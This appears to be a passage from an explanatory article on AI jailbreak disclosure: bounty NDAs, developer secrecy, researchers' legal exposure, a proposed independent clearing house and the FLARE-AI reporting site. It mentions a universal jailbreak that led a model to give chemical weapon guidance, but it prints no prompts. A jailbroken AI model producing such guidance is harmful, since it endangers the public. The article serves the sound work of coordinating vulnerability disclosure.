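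Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. Some want attention or a faster fix. Others may not know where else to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that many of the AI flaw researchers they talked to had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The third norm is indefinite confidentiality, which the biology bounties require, and researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither set of terms clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

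### Why developers want secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is the danger of the material. A working biology jailbreak is useful to a terrorist until the developer blocks it, and possibly afterwards if the block is imperfect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but argue that the agreements restrict much more than this danger justifies and mostly protect the developers' reputations. A terrorist would probably not benefit from learning, a year after a repair, that somebody had found a universal jailbreak and that the developer took four months to respond.

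Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that concern about liability may also explain why some reports go unanswered, though they have no direct evidence of it. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

Google has a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks: fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, at least where attackers copy one another.

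Developers do exchange some findings in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the Forum's member companies have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another. So a finding covered by an NDA may reach other developers, but the researcher can't count on it, and outsiders can't tell how often it happens. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they use the Forum's sharing arrangement.

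Secrecy can also drive away the people a bounty is meant to attract. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many comments on the technology forum Hacker News were hostile. Some pointed out that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet.

### Researchers outside the programmes

A researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty programme, or won't sign its agreement, has few good options. Trying to make a model produce dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Safe harbour, a company's promise not to take action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules, may not apply because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. The researcher could lose an account or face a legal threat for reporting a real problem.

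The report may also get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for such problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends. These let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method used to get it, and they provided no acknowledgement.

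Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anybody can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other vendors about it, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure after the June shutdown, not because hacking is less dangerous than biology.

Another possible explanation is that publicity about hacking also helps defenders, because they can patch the software that a jailbroken model would attack. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. This difference would justify keeping biology prompts and answers secret for much longer, but not hiding the number of universal jailbreaks or how long the repairs took.

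### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term proposal is an independent organisation between researchers and developers. A report would pass through it like this:

1. A researcher whose identity the organisation has verified submits a jailbreak, at any time of year.
2. Staff and outside specialists grade it against a standard rubric.
3. The organisation tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair.
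4. When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish with credit and receives a bounty that the developers have funded.
5. The organisation publishes statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

The plan is modeled on CERT/CC, which has played this role for ordinary software since 1988. No single vendor can suppress a finding reported there. The plan would also have helped in June, because officials could have received Amazon's report with a grade assigned by someone other than Anthropic.

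To measure the time to a fix, the organisation would need a testable definition of a fix. The software vendors that CERT/CC deals with can usually point to a version without the flaw, but an AI developer could claim to have fixed a jailbreak after blocking one prompt. A jailbreak might instead count as fixed when a new attacker who tries to adapt the technique succeeds in less than an agreed share of attempts.

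Its independence would also need protecting, since the developers would pay the bounties and help write the rubric. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

### One report, several recipients

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an existing open-source website that handles part of the disclosure process. It turns a researcher's answers to its questions into a standard report and is meant to send that report to everyone who needs it. Researchers from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face led its development.

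They began by comparing 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for details such as its version or whether the reporter had used it through a website, an API or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already gone public, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

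Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. Researchers wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. The finished form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the relevant ones. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the material can be a crime.

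The site then suggests recipients. For a jailbreak that works on three companies' models, these might be the three developers, CERT/CC and a public database of AI incidents. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it manually. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection that could be stolen. Filling in a dozen separate forms without such a tool could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

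A report to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate ordinary vulnerabilities. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. This process could reach companies that the researcher has never heard of but whose products rely on the same model.

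Much of the routing was unfinished when the FLARE-AI site opened in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. For other organisations, the reporter got a list of suggested recipients and a file to send. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped with the design, but FLARE-AI can't make any of them act on a report.

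Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could also burden the companies that receive the reports. GitHub and Apple were already struggling with large numbers of AI-generated bug reports, and a form that reaches many companies at once could spread a worthless report as easily as a good one. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to more recipients also increases the risk that it leaks. A researcher could reduce that risk by sending everyone a general description and giving the working prompts only to the developers who have to block them.
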